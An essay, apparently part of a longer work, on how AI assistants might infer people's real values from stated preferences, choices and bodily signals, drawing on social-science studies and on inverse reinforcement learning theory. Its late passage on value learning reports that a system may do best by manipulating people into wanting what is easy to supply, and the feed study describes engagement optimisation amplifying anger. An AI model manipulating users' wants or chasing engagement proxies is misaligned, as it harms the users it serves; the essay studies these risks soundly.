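Hidden values are easier to demonstrate, because researchers can compare what people say in private with what others believe about them. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, brought together 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, in groups of 30 from the same area. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The researchers then paid the men for accurate guesses about the rest of their group's answers, and about three-quarters guessed too low. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, in which most people hold an opinion but each thinks few others share it, so they keep quiet and confirm one another's mistake. In a separate survey, many Saudi men said they rarely discussed the subject with male friends and relatives, and these men misjudged others' views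 the most.

To check whether men gave the answer they thought a foreign university wanted, the researchers ran a list experiment on a national sample of about 1,500 men. Half answered the question directly. The other half saw lists of statements and reported only how many they agreed with, and for some of these men the list also included the statement about women's work. If the average is 2.1 without that statement and 2.9 with it, about 80% of the men must support it, although no man has revealed his own view. The estimate was 80%, compared with 82% for the direct question, so the men don't seem to have been hiding much from the survey.

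Next, the researchers told a random half of the men in Riyadh how many in their group had agreed, and offered all the men a choice between a gift card and signing their wives up to a job-matching service. Sign-ups rose from 21% to about 33% among men who had guessed too low, but did not rise among the others. Three to five months later, about 16% of the wives of men who had been told had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the other wives. The study was too small to show whether more of them were working.

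The most likely explanation is that the men's values stayed the same but their beliefs about what the neighbours would think changed. Bursztyn and colleagues favour this explanation, but they didn't ask the men for their own opinions again, so they can't rule out that the information persuaded some of them. Sign-ups also seemed to rise by about 11 points among the 65 men who had opposed women's work, though the group was so small that this could be chance. Those men might have changed their minds, or they might have gone along with what they now knew was the majority view.

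The statement that most men supported was also weak. A man can think women should be *allowed* to work and still not want his wife to. Among men who weren't given the information, 77% took the gift card. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* repeated the questions with students at King Saud University and again found that people underestimated support. But the pattern was very different when the questions were about how a woman's job affects her family.

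The part of the study most relevant to an assistant talking to Ruth is an experiment with about 300 women who had shown interest in making calls from home. A survey company offered them a choice between that job and interviewing people in shopping malls for 20% more pay. Only 18% of the women given no further information chose the malls. Among those first told that 82% of young married men supported women working outside the home, the figure was 15 points higher, and more of them actually turned up. A system that observed only the uninformed women would have recorded a strong preference for working at home, even though some of them were choosing based on a guess that other people would disapprove. But about two-thirds of the informed women still chose to work from home, and nothing in the experiment suggests that they were wrong about what they wanted.

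### What happens to stated values after violence

Evidence on trauma is much thinner. An ideal study would measure people's values before some of them suffered a trauma, then measure everyone's again over several years. Wars and terror attacks occasionally allow something like this. *Values Following a Major Terrorist Incident* (Verkasalo, Goodwin and Bezmenova, 2006) compared the values of young Finns surveyed before and after the 11 September 2001 attacks. Those surveyed soon afterwards rated security higher, and the ratings later moved back towards the old level, which looks like a passing response to the news. The Finns were also thousands of miles from the attacks, so the study shows more about the effects of alarm than of trauma.

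Economists have studied people much closer to the violence. In *Violence and Risk Preference* (2014), Callen and colleagues asked some Afghans to recall a frightening experience, then asked all the participants to choose between sure payments and gambles. Among people from places where attacks had occurred, those who had recalled a frightening experience preferred certainty more strongly. If people with similar histories answer differently depending on what they have just been thinking about, one interview will not reveal a settled attitude to risk. Marta might likewise defer more readily the day after a quarrel than in a quiet week.

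Violence sometimes changes people in unexpected ways. In *Violent Conflict and Behavior* (2012), Voors and colleagues found that people in Burundi who had been exposed to more violence took more risks, were less willing to wait for a larger reward, and were more generous to their neighbours. *Can War Foster Cooperation?* (Bauer and colleagues, 2016) reviewed studies from several countries and found that people exposed to war tended to be more cooperative afterwards, especially within their own group. If these effects are real, trauma can produce values that few people would want to correct. An assistant that discounted every value shaped by violence would discount this generosity too.

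These studies reveal little about someone like Marta, because they concern public violence, mostly in adulthood, and measure broad priorities or choices about money. Abuse by a parent begins before a child has settled values to measure, so researchers can't compare the child's values before and after it. Comparing abused children with others doesn't solve the problem, because their families differ in many other ways. Nobody seems to have shown how often, or by how much, childhood trauma changes what adults sincerely value.

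### When the body disagrees with the words

Another approach is to look for signs of distress that a person doesn't report. For *Psychophysiology in Attachment Interviews*, Dozier and Kobak (1992) interviewed 50 students about their childhood relationships with their parents while measuring skin conductance, which rises when people sweat slightly under stress. Some of the students played down these relationships, for example by saying their childhoods were fine while remembering little of them. These students' skin conductance rose markedly when the interviewer asked about separation, rejection or threats from their parents.

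*The Illusion of Mental Health* (Shedler, Mayman and Manis, 1993) similarly found that some people described themselves as mentally healthy on questionnaires, but a clinician who read their accounts of early memories judged them to be distressed. During mildly stressful tasks, their heart rate and blood pressure reacted more strongly than those of people rated healthy on both measures.

Both studies are decent evidence that some people who say they are untroubled are not, but neither is evidence about what those people value. A student whose palms sweat at a question about rejection may secretly long to be close to someone, or may have hated being rejected, decided to rely on nobody, and sincerely prefer it that way. Skin conductance can't distinguish between these explanations. Shedler and colleagues' result also depends on a clinician's subjective reading of written memories, though the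 physical reactions give some reason to trust it.

Psychologists who study motivation have long claimed that people's self-descriptions miss some of their motives. To measure these implicit motives, they show people ambiguous pictures, ask for a story about each, and count themes such as achievement, friendship and power. *Meta-Analytic Evidence of Low Convergence between Implicit and Explicit Measures* (Köllner and Schultheiss, 2014) reports a correlation of only about 0.13 between these scores and the same people's questionnaire answers about their motives.

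The weak correlation could mean that people hardly know what drives them, but unreliable measurement would produce one too. If r is the true correlation, and a and b are the reliabilities of the two measures, the correlation we expect to observe is

r × √(a × b).

Story scores often have low internal consistency. If theirs were 0.3 and the questionnaire's were 0.8, a perfect true correlation would show up as only 0.49, and an observed 0.13 would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.27. Defenders reply that stories aren't supposed to be consistent in this way, since someone who has just written about winning may turn to something else. Even 0.27 is low, but the two measures may capture different things. McClelland, Koestner and Weinberger argued in 1989 that stories predict what people drift towards over the years, while questionnaires predict what they deliberately choose. Someone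 whose stories are full of power but who says that power doesn't matter to them may have considered the attraction and rejected it. Anselm may be such a person, and an assistant that treated his story score as his real value would then be working to get him back to the bar.

### Differences that people inherit

Even a strong association between adversity and a value may not mean that the adversity caused it, because some of the variation in values is inherited. Twin studies estimate how much by comparing identical twins with fraternal twins, who share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If the correlation on some value is r₁ between identical twins and r₂ between fraternal twins, a simple estimate of heritability is

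h² = 2(r₁ − r₂).

If the correlation were 0.5 for identical twins and 0.3 for fraternal twins, heritability would be 0.4. Growing up in the same home would account for 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 of the variation, and the remaining half would come from experiences the twins don't share and from measurement error. The calculation assumes that identical twins aren't treated more alike than fraternal twins in ways that affect what is being measured.

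Polderman and colleagues pooled half a century of twin studies in 2015, covering 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins, and found an average heritability of 0.49. Heritability is around 0.4 for political values, and studies have also found some inherited variation in moral and religious values. Growing up in the same home usually explains less of the variation than people expect.

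Part of what looks like the effect of a bad childhood could therefore be inherited. Anxious parents may run a tense home and also have children who would have been anxious in any home. The speculative account that people learn their values mostly from the talk around them also needs some adjusting, since temperament presumably affects which of those lessons appeal to someone.

Heritability describes differences within a population, so it doesn't capture the effect of a cultural script that everyone shares. If every girl in Ruth's town learns that mothers stay at home, the heritability of wanting a job could be high there even though the lesson had lowered every woman's wish for one. A heritability of 0.4 also doesn't mean that 40% of Ruth's own preference came from her parents' genes. Comparing identical twins when only one suffered a trauma would be more informative, because they share their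 genes and most of their upbringing, though the traumatized twin's reaction may have affected the other.

### Tests for a malformed value

These designs suggest five things that one could try with a person whose value seems doubtful.

The most natural test is to expose people to alternatives. Ruth could spend a few mornings keeping the corner shop's books and then say whether she still doesn't want a job. If she wants to carry on, her earlier answer depended on what she knew at the time. That doesn't prove it was malformed, because people come to like many things they try, and she may have learned a new script from the shopkeeper's praise to replace the town's. It would help to run the test in reverse too, with women who have jobs spending some months at home. If they also changed their minds, exposure would just be making people like whatever they were doing. If only the women who started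 at home changed their minds, and could say what they had found out, the case against the old value would be stronger. The women who agree to try the shop will also probably be the ones already tempted by it.

Privacy tests check whether an audience influenced what someone said. List experiments and coin-toss surveys can detect this only in groups. The Saudi experiments add another version, in which we could ask Ruth what she thinks her neighbours believe, tell her what they actually said in a survey, and see whether her own answer changes. A change would suggest that she had been avoiding disapproval. But someone who follows the majority would change too, and would change back if the next survey went the other way. If her answer stays the same, it may still come from a cultural script that she has internalised, because privacy only removes the influence of other people listening.

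People's reported values can change dramatically once a threat is removed. Vasanti, who had regarded her husband's abuse as part of a woman's lot, eventually left him. According to *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, she now has firm views about her bodily integrity and helps other battered women report their cases to the police. It would be perverse to insist that her earlier acceptance reflected her real values. But her story doesn't show that safety changed her views, because leaving also brought her new friends and a cause, and either could have changed them. A report that stays the same without the threat is harder to interpret. If Marta's husband has never raised his voice and she still defers to him, she may like deferring, or she may still feel a fear that she learned from another man. An assistant can rarely remove a threat, but it can notice whether her answers differ between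 calm and frightening times, as they did for the Afghans.

Bodily measures show that a subject matters to someone, but not whether they feel positively or negatively about it. Ruth's pulse may rise at the word "job" because she is afraid of workplaces, because she badly wants to be in one, or because she is tired of the question. A calm reaction proves very little, but a strong reaction from someone who says she has no feelings about work contradicts her and would justify a gentle follow-up.

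Finally, one can ask people where a value came from. If Ruth says that she stopped wanting a job at around the fortieth rejection, she is offering an explanation that nobody else is likely to know, and an assistant can check it against old letters or messages. But her explanation may be no better than the shoppers' reasons for choosing their stockings. Trauma is also now a very familiar explanation. Someone who has read that fear of conflict comes from a harsh parent may come to remember their own parent as harsh, and their account of the value's origin would then itself be a cultural script. Even an accurate account only identifies the cause, which doesn't by itself discredit the value.

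Nobody has validated any of the five tests against a group of people whose values were known to be malformed, and it is hard to see how anyone could, since there is no agreed way to choose such a group. Researchers can only check whether the tests agree with one another and with what people later say about their former selves.

No one appears to have tested an alignment dataset for the effects of trauma, either. Developers sometimes balance their samples by age, sex and politics, as the trial of Moral Graph Elicitation did, but this doesn't show which participants have experienced trauma. Pooling their answers would also hide an effect. Suppose a fifth of raters have a history of abuse and choose the more submissive of two answers 70% of the time, while the others choose it 60% of the time. The pooled figure is 62%, which wouldn't look suspicious. To detect the difference, developers would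 have to ask raters about abuse, which many would reasonably refuse to discuss with a company that pays them by the task. If developers did find a difference, they would still have to decide whether abuse had distorted the survivors' answers or whether the survivors had noticed something about conflict that the other raters had missed.

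## Inferring values from choices instead of words

Questionnaires, interviews and privacy checks all depend at some point on what people say about themselves. An assistant could instead watch what Ruth does. She turned down a job last year, and unlike a survey answer, that refusal cost her a salary. Economists have long trusted this kind of evidence more than talk, and AI researchers have built methods for learning from it. But inferring a value from a choice requires assumptions about how the person turns values into choices. Whatever shaped what Ruth says about her values may also have shaped her refusal.

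### From purchases to preferences

The economist Paul Samuelson introduced the theory of revealed preference in 1938 and developed it in a 1948 paper, *Consumption Theory in Terms of Revealed Preference*. Its basic rule is that if people buy one bundle of goods when they could have afforded another, they prefer the one they bought.

Suppose that in March a takeaway meal costs $20 and an hour of babysitting costs $10. Ruth spends $60 on two takeaways and two hours of babysitting. She could have bought one takeaway and four hours of babysitting for the same money, so by Samuelson's rule she prefers what she bought. In April takeaways fall to $10. She now buys one takeaway and four hours of babysitting for $50, although her March bundle would have cost only $40. No stable ranking in which she prefers more to less can explain both purchases. If a shopper's purchases contain no such contradiction,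 either directly or through a chain of purchases, an economist can construct a utility function that the shopper behaves as if she were maximising.

This test detects inconsistent choices but misses consistent mistakes. A man who buys a packet of cigarettes every day will appear to value smoking, even if he has tried to quit six times. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call revealed preference an often acceptable approximation, but note that people who fail to achieve something achievable didn't necessarily want to fail.

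### Inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and works out how to behave. For example, a system might estimate from a taxi driver's routes how many extra minutes the driver would travel to avoid a toll. Designers often want the reward rather than a copy of the behaviour, because the reward still applies in new situations, such as another city where the driver's memorised turns would be useless. The reward also allows the system to do better than the person it learned from.

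The first methods, which Ng and Russell published in 2000 and Abbeel and Ng in 2004, searched for the reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. Most researchers have since moved to an assumption that Ziebart and colleagues introduced to the field in 2008, that people choose better options more often, but with noise. The probability of choosing option a is

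P(a) = e^(βu(a)) / Σ e^(βu(b)),

where the sum runs over all the options b, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better ones. If β is 0 they choose at random, and if it is very large they nearly always choose the best. With two options and a β of 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula that designers fit to paired comparisons.

Many human mistakes, though, are systematic rather than random. Suppose Ruth means to be asleep by eleven, but on 27 nights out of 30 she is still looking at her phone at one. With β set to 1, the formula gives the phone a utility ln(27/3) ≈ 2.2 higher than sleep. A noisy chooser who preferred sleep would choose it on more than half of the nights, so the model can't represent Ruth's own view that she keeps doing something she doesn't want to do. Another year of the same behavior would only make the system more confident that she prefers the phone. Evans and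 colleagues showed in 2015 that systematic errors can mislead inference in this way, and built models that include specific biases, such as giving too much weight to the present. Their approach can correct for biases that someone has thought to include in the model.

Another weakness of the formula is that the choice probabilities depend only on the product of β and u. If we double β and halve all the utilities, every probability stays the same, so a mild preference that someone follows carefully looks like a strong one that they follow carelessly. Reversing the signs of both β and u also leaves the probabilities unchanged. Someone with a β of −1, who tends to choose what they like least, behaves exactly like someone with a β of 1 and the opposite tastes. Researchers sensibly assume that β is positive, but they cannot confirm this by observing the person's choices.

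### Any behaviour fits any values

Armstrong and Mindermann proved a much more general version of this result. They start with three definitions:

- A policy π specifies what the person does in every situation.
- A reward function R gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1, according to how much the person values it.
- A planner p turns a reward function into a policy. It includes all of the person's good sense, biases and blunders.

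They then make the observer's task as easy as possible by assuming the observer already knows the person's whole policy π, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. The observer only has to split this policy into a planner p and a reward R such that p(R) = π.

For any policy π and any reward function, there is a planner that produces π from that reward function. One such planner returns π no matter what reward function it is given. So even perfect knowledge of someone's behaviour doesn't rule out any reward function.

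Ruth's refusal of the job illustrates this. Here are three explanations, each of which predicts that she will say no:

| Explanation | Reward for accepting | Reward for declining | Planner | What a helpful assistant would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational and averse to the job | 0 | 1 | Picks the action with the highest reward | Stop sending her job adverts |
| Perverse and keen on the job | 0 | −1 | Picks the action with the lowest reward | Get her the job |
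| Indifferent, acting by habit | 0 | 0 | Declines, whatever the rewards are | Nothing, since neither outcome matters to her |

Watching her turn down ten more jobs wouldn't help, because all three explanations predict ten more refusals. Watching her do other things wouldn't help either, unless we assume something about what she wants from them. For example, the fact that she eats when she is hungry shows she isn't perverse only if we assume she likes food, since a perverse person who hated food would also eat.

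It is quite believable that Ruth's planner is perverse only about workplaces, though nobody believes she is perverse in everything she does. After being assaulted in her first job, she might still want to work and pursue most of her aims sensibly, but back out whenever an offer becomes real. The habit explanation is also believable if it means that she declines because other women in her town do, and has never considered whether she would mind working. An assistant that saw only her refusal couldn't tell either of these from a settled preference for staying at home.

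Researchers already knew of other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning. Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by a positive number, leaves the best behaviour unchanged, so observing behaviour can't detect the difference. This is harmless because the ranking of outcomes also stays the same. Other rewards fit only because the person hasn't faced enough different situations, and further observation can rule them out. The ambiguity between planner and reward is more serious because it remains after all possible observations and can reverse the ranking.

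### How much a wrong guess can cost

The cost of acting on the wrong reward function is its regret, which in this literature means a loss of value and not a feeling. If V\*(R) is the value of the best possible policy under reward R, and V(π, R) is the value of the policy that the system follows, then

regret(π, R) = V\*(R) − V(π, R).

Armstrong and Mindermann apply a 2017 theorem by Everitt and colleagues. It implies that for any policy a system follows, there is a reward function under which that policy's regret is at least half the largest regret possible for any policy under any reward function. Behaviour doesn't rule out any reward function, so the system can't exclude that one.

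To see where the half comes from, suppose an assistant can decide whether Ruth takes the job. If she wants it, taking it is worth 1 and staying at home is worth −1. If she doesn't, the numbers are reversed. If the assistant picks either option, it risks the maximum regret of 2. If it tosses a coin, its expected regret is 1 whether or not she wants the job. That is half of the maximum, and no other strategy guarantees a lower expected regret.

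This bound is for the worst case, and assistants may usually do better. If the assistant is 95% sure that Ruth doesn't want the job, leaving her at home has an expected regret of only 0.05 × 2 = 0.1. But it can't have got the 95% from her behaviour without first assuming something about how people's actions relate to their values.

### Why preferring simple explanations does not help

When many explanations fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that simplicity doesn't favour the sensible explanation of Ruth's choices, even though it seems needlessly complicated to suppose that she wants a job and works against herself.

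They measure the simplicity of an explanation by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a full description of it. Their argument has four steps:

1. Anyone who has a planner and a reward can get the behaviour by applying one to the other, which takes very little extra code. So no explanation can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
2. Given the behaviour, it takes very little extra code to write down a trivial explanation. One is that everything Ruth does is exactly what she wants. Another is that she wants the opposite of everything she does, and a third is that she wants nothing. These are the explanations in the table, extended to her whole life, and they are about as simple as any explanation can be.
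3. A sensible explanation has to include her biases and their sizes, so it is probably longer. In one well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for things, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's planner would have to cover details like these.
4. Take any explanation (p, R), sensible or not, and define −p as the planner that does with any reward what p does with its negative. Then −p applied to −R gives p(R), which is the same behaviour. The new explanation is only a couple of minus signs longer, so simplicity can't distinguish between what Ruth wants and the exact opposite.

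Other measures of simplicity don't seem to fix this. Trivial explanations are still among the simplest when slow programs are penalised. Asking only for a simple reward doesn't help, since the simplest is to want nothing, and asking only for a simple planner doesn't help either, since "pick the highest reward" is very short. A designer could ban specific trivial explanations, but would then probably get hybrids, in which Ruth is perfectly rational in half of her life and wants nothing in the other half.

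The third step is the weakest, and Armstrong and Mindermann call it a conjecture. A sensible account of Ruth could be long and still be the shortest way to generate her behaviour, if her brain really contains something like goals and habits. Physicists face a similar difficulty, since "things happen exactly as they happen" fits every observation, yet preferring simple laws has worked very well for them. But physicists mainly want predictions, so if two theories predict the same events, it may hardly matter which one they use. An assistant has to act on what it thinks Ruth wants, and two explanations that predict identical behaviour can call for opposite actions. The fourth step doesn't depend on the conjecture.

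Evidence about how a person's brain reaches a decision could help, but it needs interpreting too. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, he is betting with great confidence, and she stays in. She may want his money, and have calculated from the cards that he will probably lose. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he will. If Alice were a computer program, we could read the code and see whether her decision used the cards or Bob's manner. But this works only if the variable called "probability of winning" actually represents that probability, and neurons aren't labelled.

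### A report is behaviour too

The assistant can't avoid all of this by asking Ruth whether she wanted the job, because her answer is also something she does. If she says "I don't want to work", she may be averse to work and honest. She may also be keen on work, afraid of it, and used to giving the answer that ends the conversation. Or she may have no preference, but have a habit of declining jobs and another of saying she doesn't want them. The theorem applies to speech as well as other behavior, so her words can also fit any values.

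Asking people about their values avoids the result only because we assume that they tend to answer truthfully. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption normative, since it is partly a decision about what counts as someone's values. Revealed preference theory relies on another normative assumption, that people tend to choose what they value.

The essay *Normative assumptions* argues that data cannot replace the assumption about honesty. A system could be trained to spot lies and half-truths from examples, but somebody has to label the examples, so the designer is "just asking humans again, at a meta level". If Ruth labels her own answers, she can mislead the system through her labels too. If her neighbours label them, the system will learn what they think a woman like Ruth would say when she is lying. The checks on reports described earlier have the same limit. We trust what Ruth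 says in private more than what she says in front of her husband because we assume that people hide things to avoid trouble, but a perverse person might be candid in front of her husband and lie when she had nothing to fear.

Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people judge one another's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Observed behaviour and a preference for simple explanations can't produce that agreement, so people must share some normative assumptions. The theorem shows that a designer has to supply such assumptions, and that a system that seems to learn values purely from data has some of these assumptions built in.

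### Thirteen choices against a written prompt

Which assumption works better is partly a practical question. Ellis and Huang (2026) tested both on 267 adults in the United States in *Should I State or Should I Show?*. Participants first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. They then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose lotteries for them, and could look back at their own choices as they wrote. Finally, they made 13 new choices themselves. Their bonus could depend on what the agent chose, so they had a reason to write good instructions.

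One copy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 received a participant's 13 old choices, and another received the written prompt. The copy with the choices predicted 74% of the new choices, and the copy with the prompt predicted 71%. An agent given no information about the participant predicted 65%. Two old choices were enough to match the prompt's accuracy if they came from the harder questions or from questions designed to reveal common departures from standard theory. Two choices from easy questions raised accuracy only to 68%, probably because nearly everyone answers those questions the same way.

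A written prompt could have conveyed the same information as the choices. Ellis and Huang had Claude write a prompt based on each participant's 13 choices. An agent using that prompt got 73%, about as good as using the choices directly. Claude's prompts averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for the participants' own. So the participants' difficulty seems to have been in describing their preferences.

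Participants also couldn't tell which method worked better for them. Choices worked better for 46% of them and prompts for 28%, with the rest tied. When asked which agent should decide for them, 56% of those without a tie picked the better one, which is not distinguishable from guessing. An assistant therefore shouldn't rely on Ruth to say whether it would learn more from her words or her actions.

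The advantage of choices was small, less than half a question out of 13, and the scoring favoured them. Ellis and Huang tested how well each method predicted further choices, so an agent that reproduced a participant's mistakes got credit for it. This matters because the advantage came from questions that first offered a sure prize M or a 4/5 chance of a larger prize H, then divided both chances by four, leaving a 1/4 chance of M or a 1/5 chance of H. On the standard theory, someone who takes the sure prize has u(M) > 4/5 × u(H). Dividing both sides by four gives 1/4 × u(M) > 1/5 × u(H), so they should choose M again, but people often switch to H.

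Both methods were about equally good at predicting participants who showed no inconsistencies of this kind. Each inconsistency made predictions from the prompt 4.1 percentage points less accurate, but predictions from the choices only 2.6 points less accurate. Ellis and Huang suggest that inconsistent participants have more complicated preferences, which are harder to put into words. Another possibility is that they wrote down the rule they wanted to follow and then broke it. In that case, the prompt would have been the better guide to what they valued, but the experiment would have counted it as worse.

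Lotteries also leave little room for trauma or cultural scripts to influence choices. People in Ruth's town have firm opinions about working mothers, but not about which lottery a mother should choose. Fear can affect choices about risk, as it did for the Afghans who had recalled a frightening experience, but participants had no husband or neighbours to please. The results are therefore good evidence that people struggle to describe their attitudes to risk, but they don't help much in deciding whether an assistant should trust Ruth's refusal more than her explanation of it.

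### When people choose what they say they don't want

Social media companies have relied on users' choices on a huge scale. In April 2023 Twitter, now X, ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including replying, reposting and staying on a post for at least two minutes. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) collected the ten posts that this algorithm would have shown each of 806 users and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. The users rated all the posts without knowing which set each came from.

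Overall, users liked the posts the algorithm chose slightly more than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they liked its political posts less, by 0.18 standard deviations. Its political posts expressed much more anger (by 0.75 standard deviations), and its selection left people feeling worse about their political opponents. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm increased the time people spent on the site, so someone who looked only at engagement would have concluded that users wanted the posts it showed them.

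When Milli and colleagues reordered the roughly twenty posts by whether each user wanted to see more like them, the top ten were less angry and less partisan. But almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing posts by the user's opponents. The share of political posts attacking the other side stayed about the same, while attacks on the user's own side became rarer. What people say they want to read can be distorted in its own way, and people may well still want to hear their opponents insulted after reflecting on it.

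The study also doesn't cleanly separate words from choices, because users had chosen whom to follow. A chronological feed reflects those slower choices, and users preferred it for political posts. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole, and the users rated posts one by one instead of scrolling past them. The study is still strong evidence that quick reactions can be a worse guide than either a deliberate choice or an answer to a simple question.

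Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain how even a platform that wants only to please its users could make this mistake. They compare the platform to a party host who sees that a guest has nearly emptied a bowl of crisps. The host might refill it, although the guest is hoping someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would have been fine.

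In their model, an impulsive system and a thoughtful one share control of a person. After each item on the platform, the thoughtful system remains interested with probability q. Whether or not it does, the impulsive system carries on to the next item with probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the content's "moreishness". Each item is worth v on average while the thoughtful system is interested and nothing afterwards, and the time it takes would be worth W elsewhere. For someone who visits the platform, the expected number of items per session is

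T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

and the expected net benefit, as the thoughtful system judges it, is

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

Suppose that v is 1.5, W is 1, q is 0.8 and p is 0. Ruth looks at five items per session and gains 2.5. If the platform finds material that holds her real interest for longer, raising q to 5/6, she looks at six items and gains 3. If it instead makes its material more moreish, raising p to 1/2, she also looks at six items but gains only 1.5. The platform sees the same increase in engagement in both cases. If it keeps raising p, sessions reach 7.5 items, at which point she gains nothing. If p rises any further, she stops visiting, and her engagement, which had risen steadily with p, falls to zero.

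A little data of another kind can help distinguish people whose thoughtful system is still interested from people who are only hooked. Platforms could ask people to rate their sessions and check whether longer ones get better ratings, or ask how long they wanted to stay and compare that with how long they did. They could also insert a break, after which people who are still interested will mostly carry on and people who are only hooked will often leave.

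Kleinberg and colleagues assume from the start that the thoughtful system's preferences are the real ones, rather than deriving this from behaviour. This is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. It is easy to accept for crisps but would be harder to accept for Marta, whose impulse to object to her husband's plans may be healthier than her considered view that she shouldn't.

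A system can also change the behaviour it is learning from. Armstrong and Mindermann mention manipulative adverts, which get people to buy a product, so the sales data suggest that they like it. They show that a system that assigns even a small probability to an induced want being a real value may do best, by its own estimate, by making people want something easy to supply.

### Learning the value or the surface pattern

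Even when someone's choices express their values, a model has to infer which feature of the options they cared about. Suppose a patient keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain treatments, and all of those doctors happen to be in family medicine. The model might infer that the patient values being well informed, or that the patient likes family doctors.

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on this ambiguity. A model reads 5, 20 or 40 examples in which a user always prefers, for example, an AI tool that avoids harm and writes formally over one that promotes justice and writes informally. The model then predicts whether the user would choose an informal tool that avoids harm or a formal one that promotes justice. If it picks the tool that avoids harm, it has followed the value instead of the style.

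Nine models followed the value only 30% of the time on average. More examples made no difference, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Telling the models to follow the underlying value raised the figure to 33%, and asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25%. They did best when the preferred value was tradition, which they followed 51% of the time. All nine date from 2025 or earlier, so current systems may do much better.

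A low score doesn't necessarily reflect a mistake. The examples fit a love of formal writing exactly as well as a wish to avoid harm, so they can't show which the user has. The benchmark treats the value as the right answer because people generally care more about harm than style, an assumption that comes from outside the data. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that it isn't always reasonable to predict the choice that fits the value. They checked that people could match the options to the values when told what the user cared about, but they didn't give people the main test, so there is no human score to compare with 30%.

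The result suggests that a model can predict someone's choices well for a long time even if it is wrong about what they want. If every job Ruth turned down was both full-time and in an office, an assistant might infer that she dislikes offices when she actually minds the hours. Its predictions would be correct until someone offered her a part-time job in an office.

### What choices inherit from the past

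If the preference of Elster's fox adapted to what he could get, his actions adapted with it. He doesn't praise the grapes or reach for them, so an observer who distrusts what he says will learn nothing new from what he does. Ruth may also have stopped applying for jobs when she stopped wanting one. An assistant might take her choices as separate confirmation of her words, but if forty rejections produced both, it would be counting the same evidence twice. Marta's case is similar, since she says she likes to leave decisions to her husband and has left them to him for years.

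Choices can be more distorted than words. If Marta would face a week of silence for disagreeing, her agreement mainly shows that she wants to avoid the silence. She could tell an assistant, "I'd have liked the other house, but it wasn't worth the row", but a record of her decisions wouldn't include that. Choices also depend on people's beliefs. Some of the Saudi women had chosen to work from home because they wrongly guessed that others would disapprove of them working outside it.

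In other cases a choice reveals what a person won't say. If Ruth says she has no interest in working but reads job adverts on the library computer every Thursday, the assistant has good reason to ask her about it privately, without assuming that she really wants to work, since she might be looking on her daughter's behalf.

Old choices have an advantage over present reports because they are dated. Ruth's forty applications show that in her twenties she wanted a job enough to keep trying, even if she now remembers never having cared much. A model that assumes fixed values would average her earlier and later preferences, and a model that gives more weight to recent behaviour would mostly ignore the applications. The record can show that she changed, but not whether she came to want the job less because she couldn't get it or because she found something she liked better.

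An assistant that learns from Ruth's choices may also narrow her options further. Suppose it stops showing her job adverts because it notices that she ignores them. It would then collect a year of data in which she never chose a job, but it would not have offered her any during that time.

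## Combining words, choices and feelings into one value function

Suppose Ruth tells the assistant that a wife doesn't need money or plans of her own. But she has opened a savings account in her own name, learned to drive, and taken over the paperwork her husband used to do. Her choices suggest that she likes independence, though her words suggest that she dislikes it.

According to a theorem in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), combining two sources of evidence narrows down the possible value functions if each source rules out some that the other allows. However, most sources seem to leave much the same possibilities open. The theorem assumes that the designer has modelled each source correctly, and when two sources contradict each other, at least one of the models is probably wrong. *Combining reward information from multiple sources*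 (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. She may have mentioned the toast to impress her friends, or she may want to eat better but keep giving in to temptation.

### Why averaging can mislead

Suppose the assistant is estimating w, the weight Ruth puts on independence. It measures w as the difference in utility, on the Bradley-Terry scale, between two options that differ only in how much independence they give her. The estimate from her report is −2, which means she would pick the more independent option 12% of the time. The estimate from her choices is +1, which means she would pick it 73% of the time. Each estimate has a standard error of 0.5.

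The usual method treats both figures as noisy readings of one true weight and averages them:

(−2 + 1) / 2 = −0.5, with a standard error of 0.5 / √2 ≈ 0.35.

The assistant would now expect Ruth to pick the more independent option 38% of the time, which neither source supports. It would also be 95% sure that the weight lies between about −1.2 and +0.2, a range that excludes both figures it started from. It would be just as confident if the two sources had agreed.

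Averaging is sometimes reasonable. In another of Krasheninnikov and colleagues' examples, Alice asks for the shortest flight but has usually bought cheap ones. She can fly for $1 in nine hours, $2 in five, $6 in two or $9 in one. Her request suggests that she values an hour nine times as much as a dollar, and her past purchases suggest the reverse. If the assistant gives the request and the purchases equal weight, it books the five-hour flight for $2. That could well suit her, because people trade money against time and she may have overstated her hurry. Asking her before booking would still be better.

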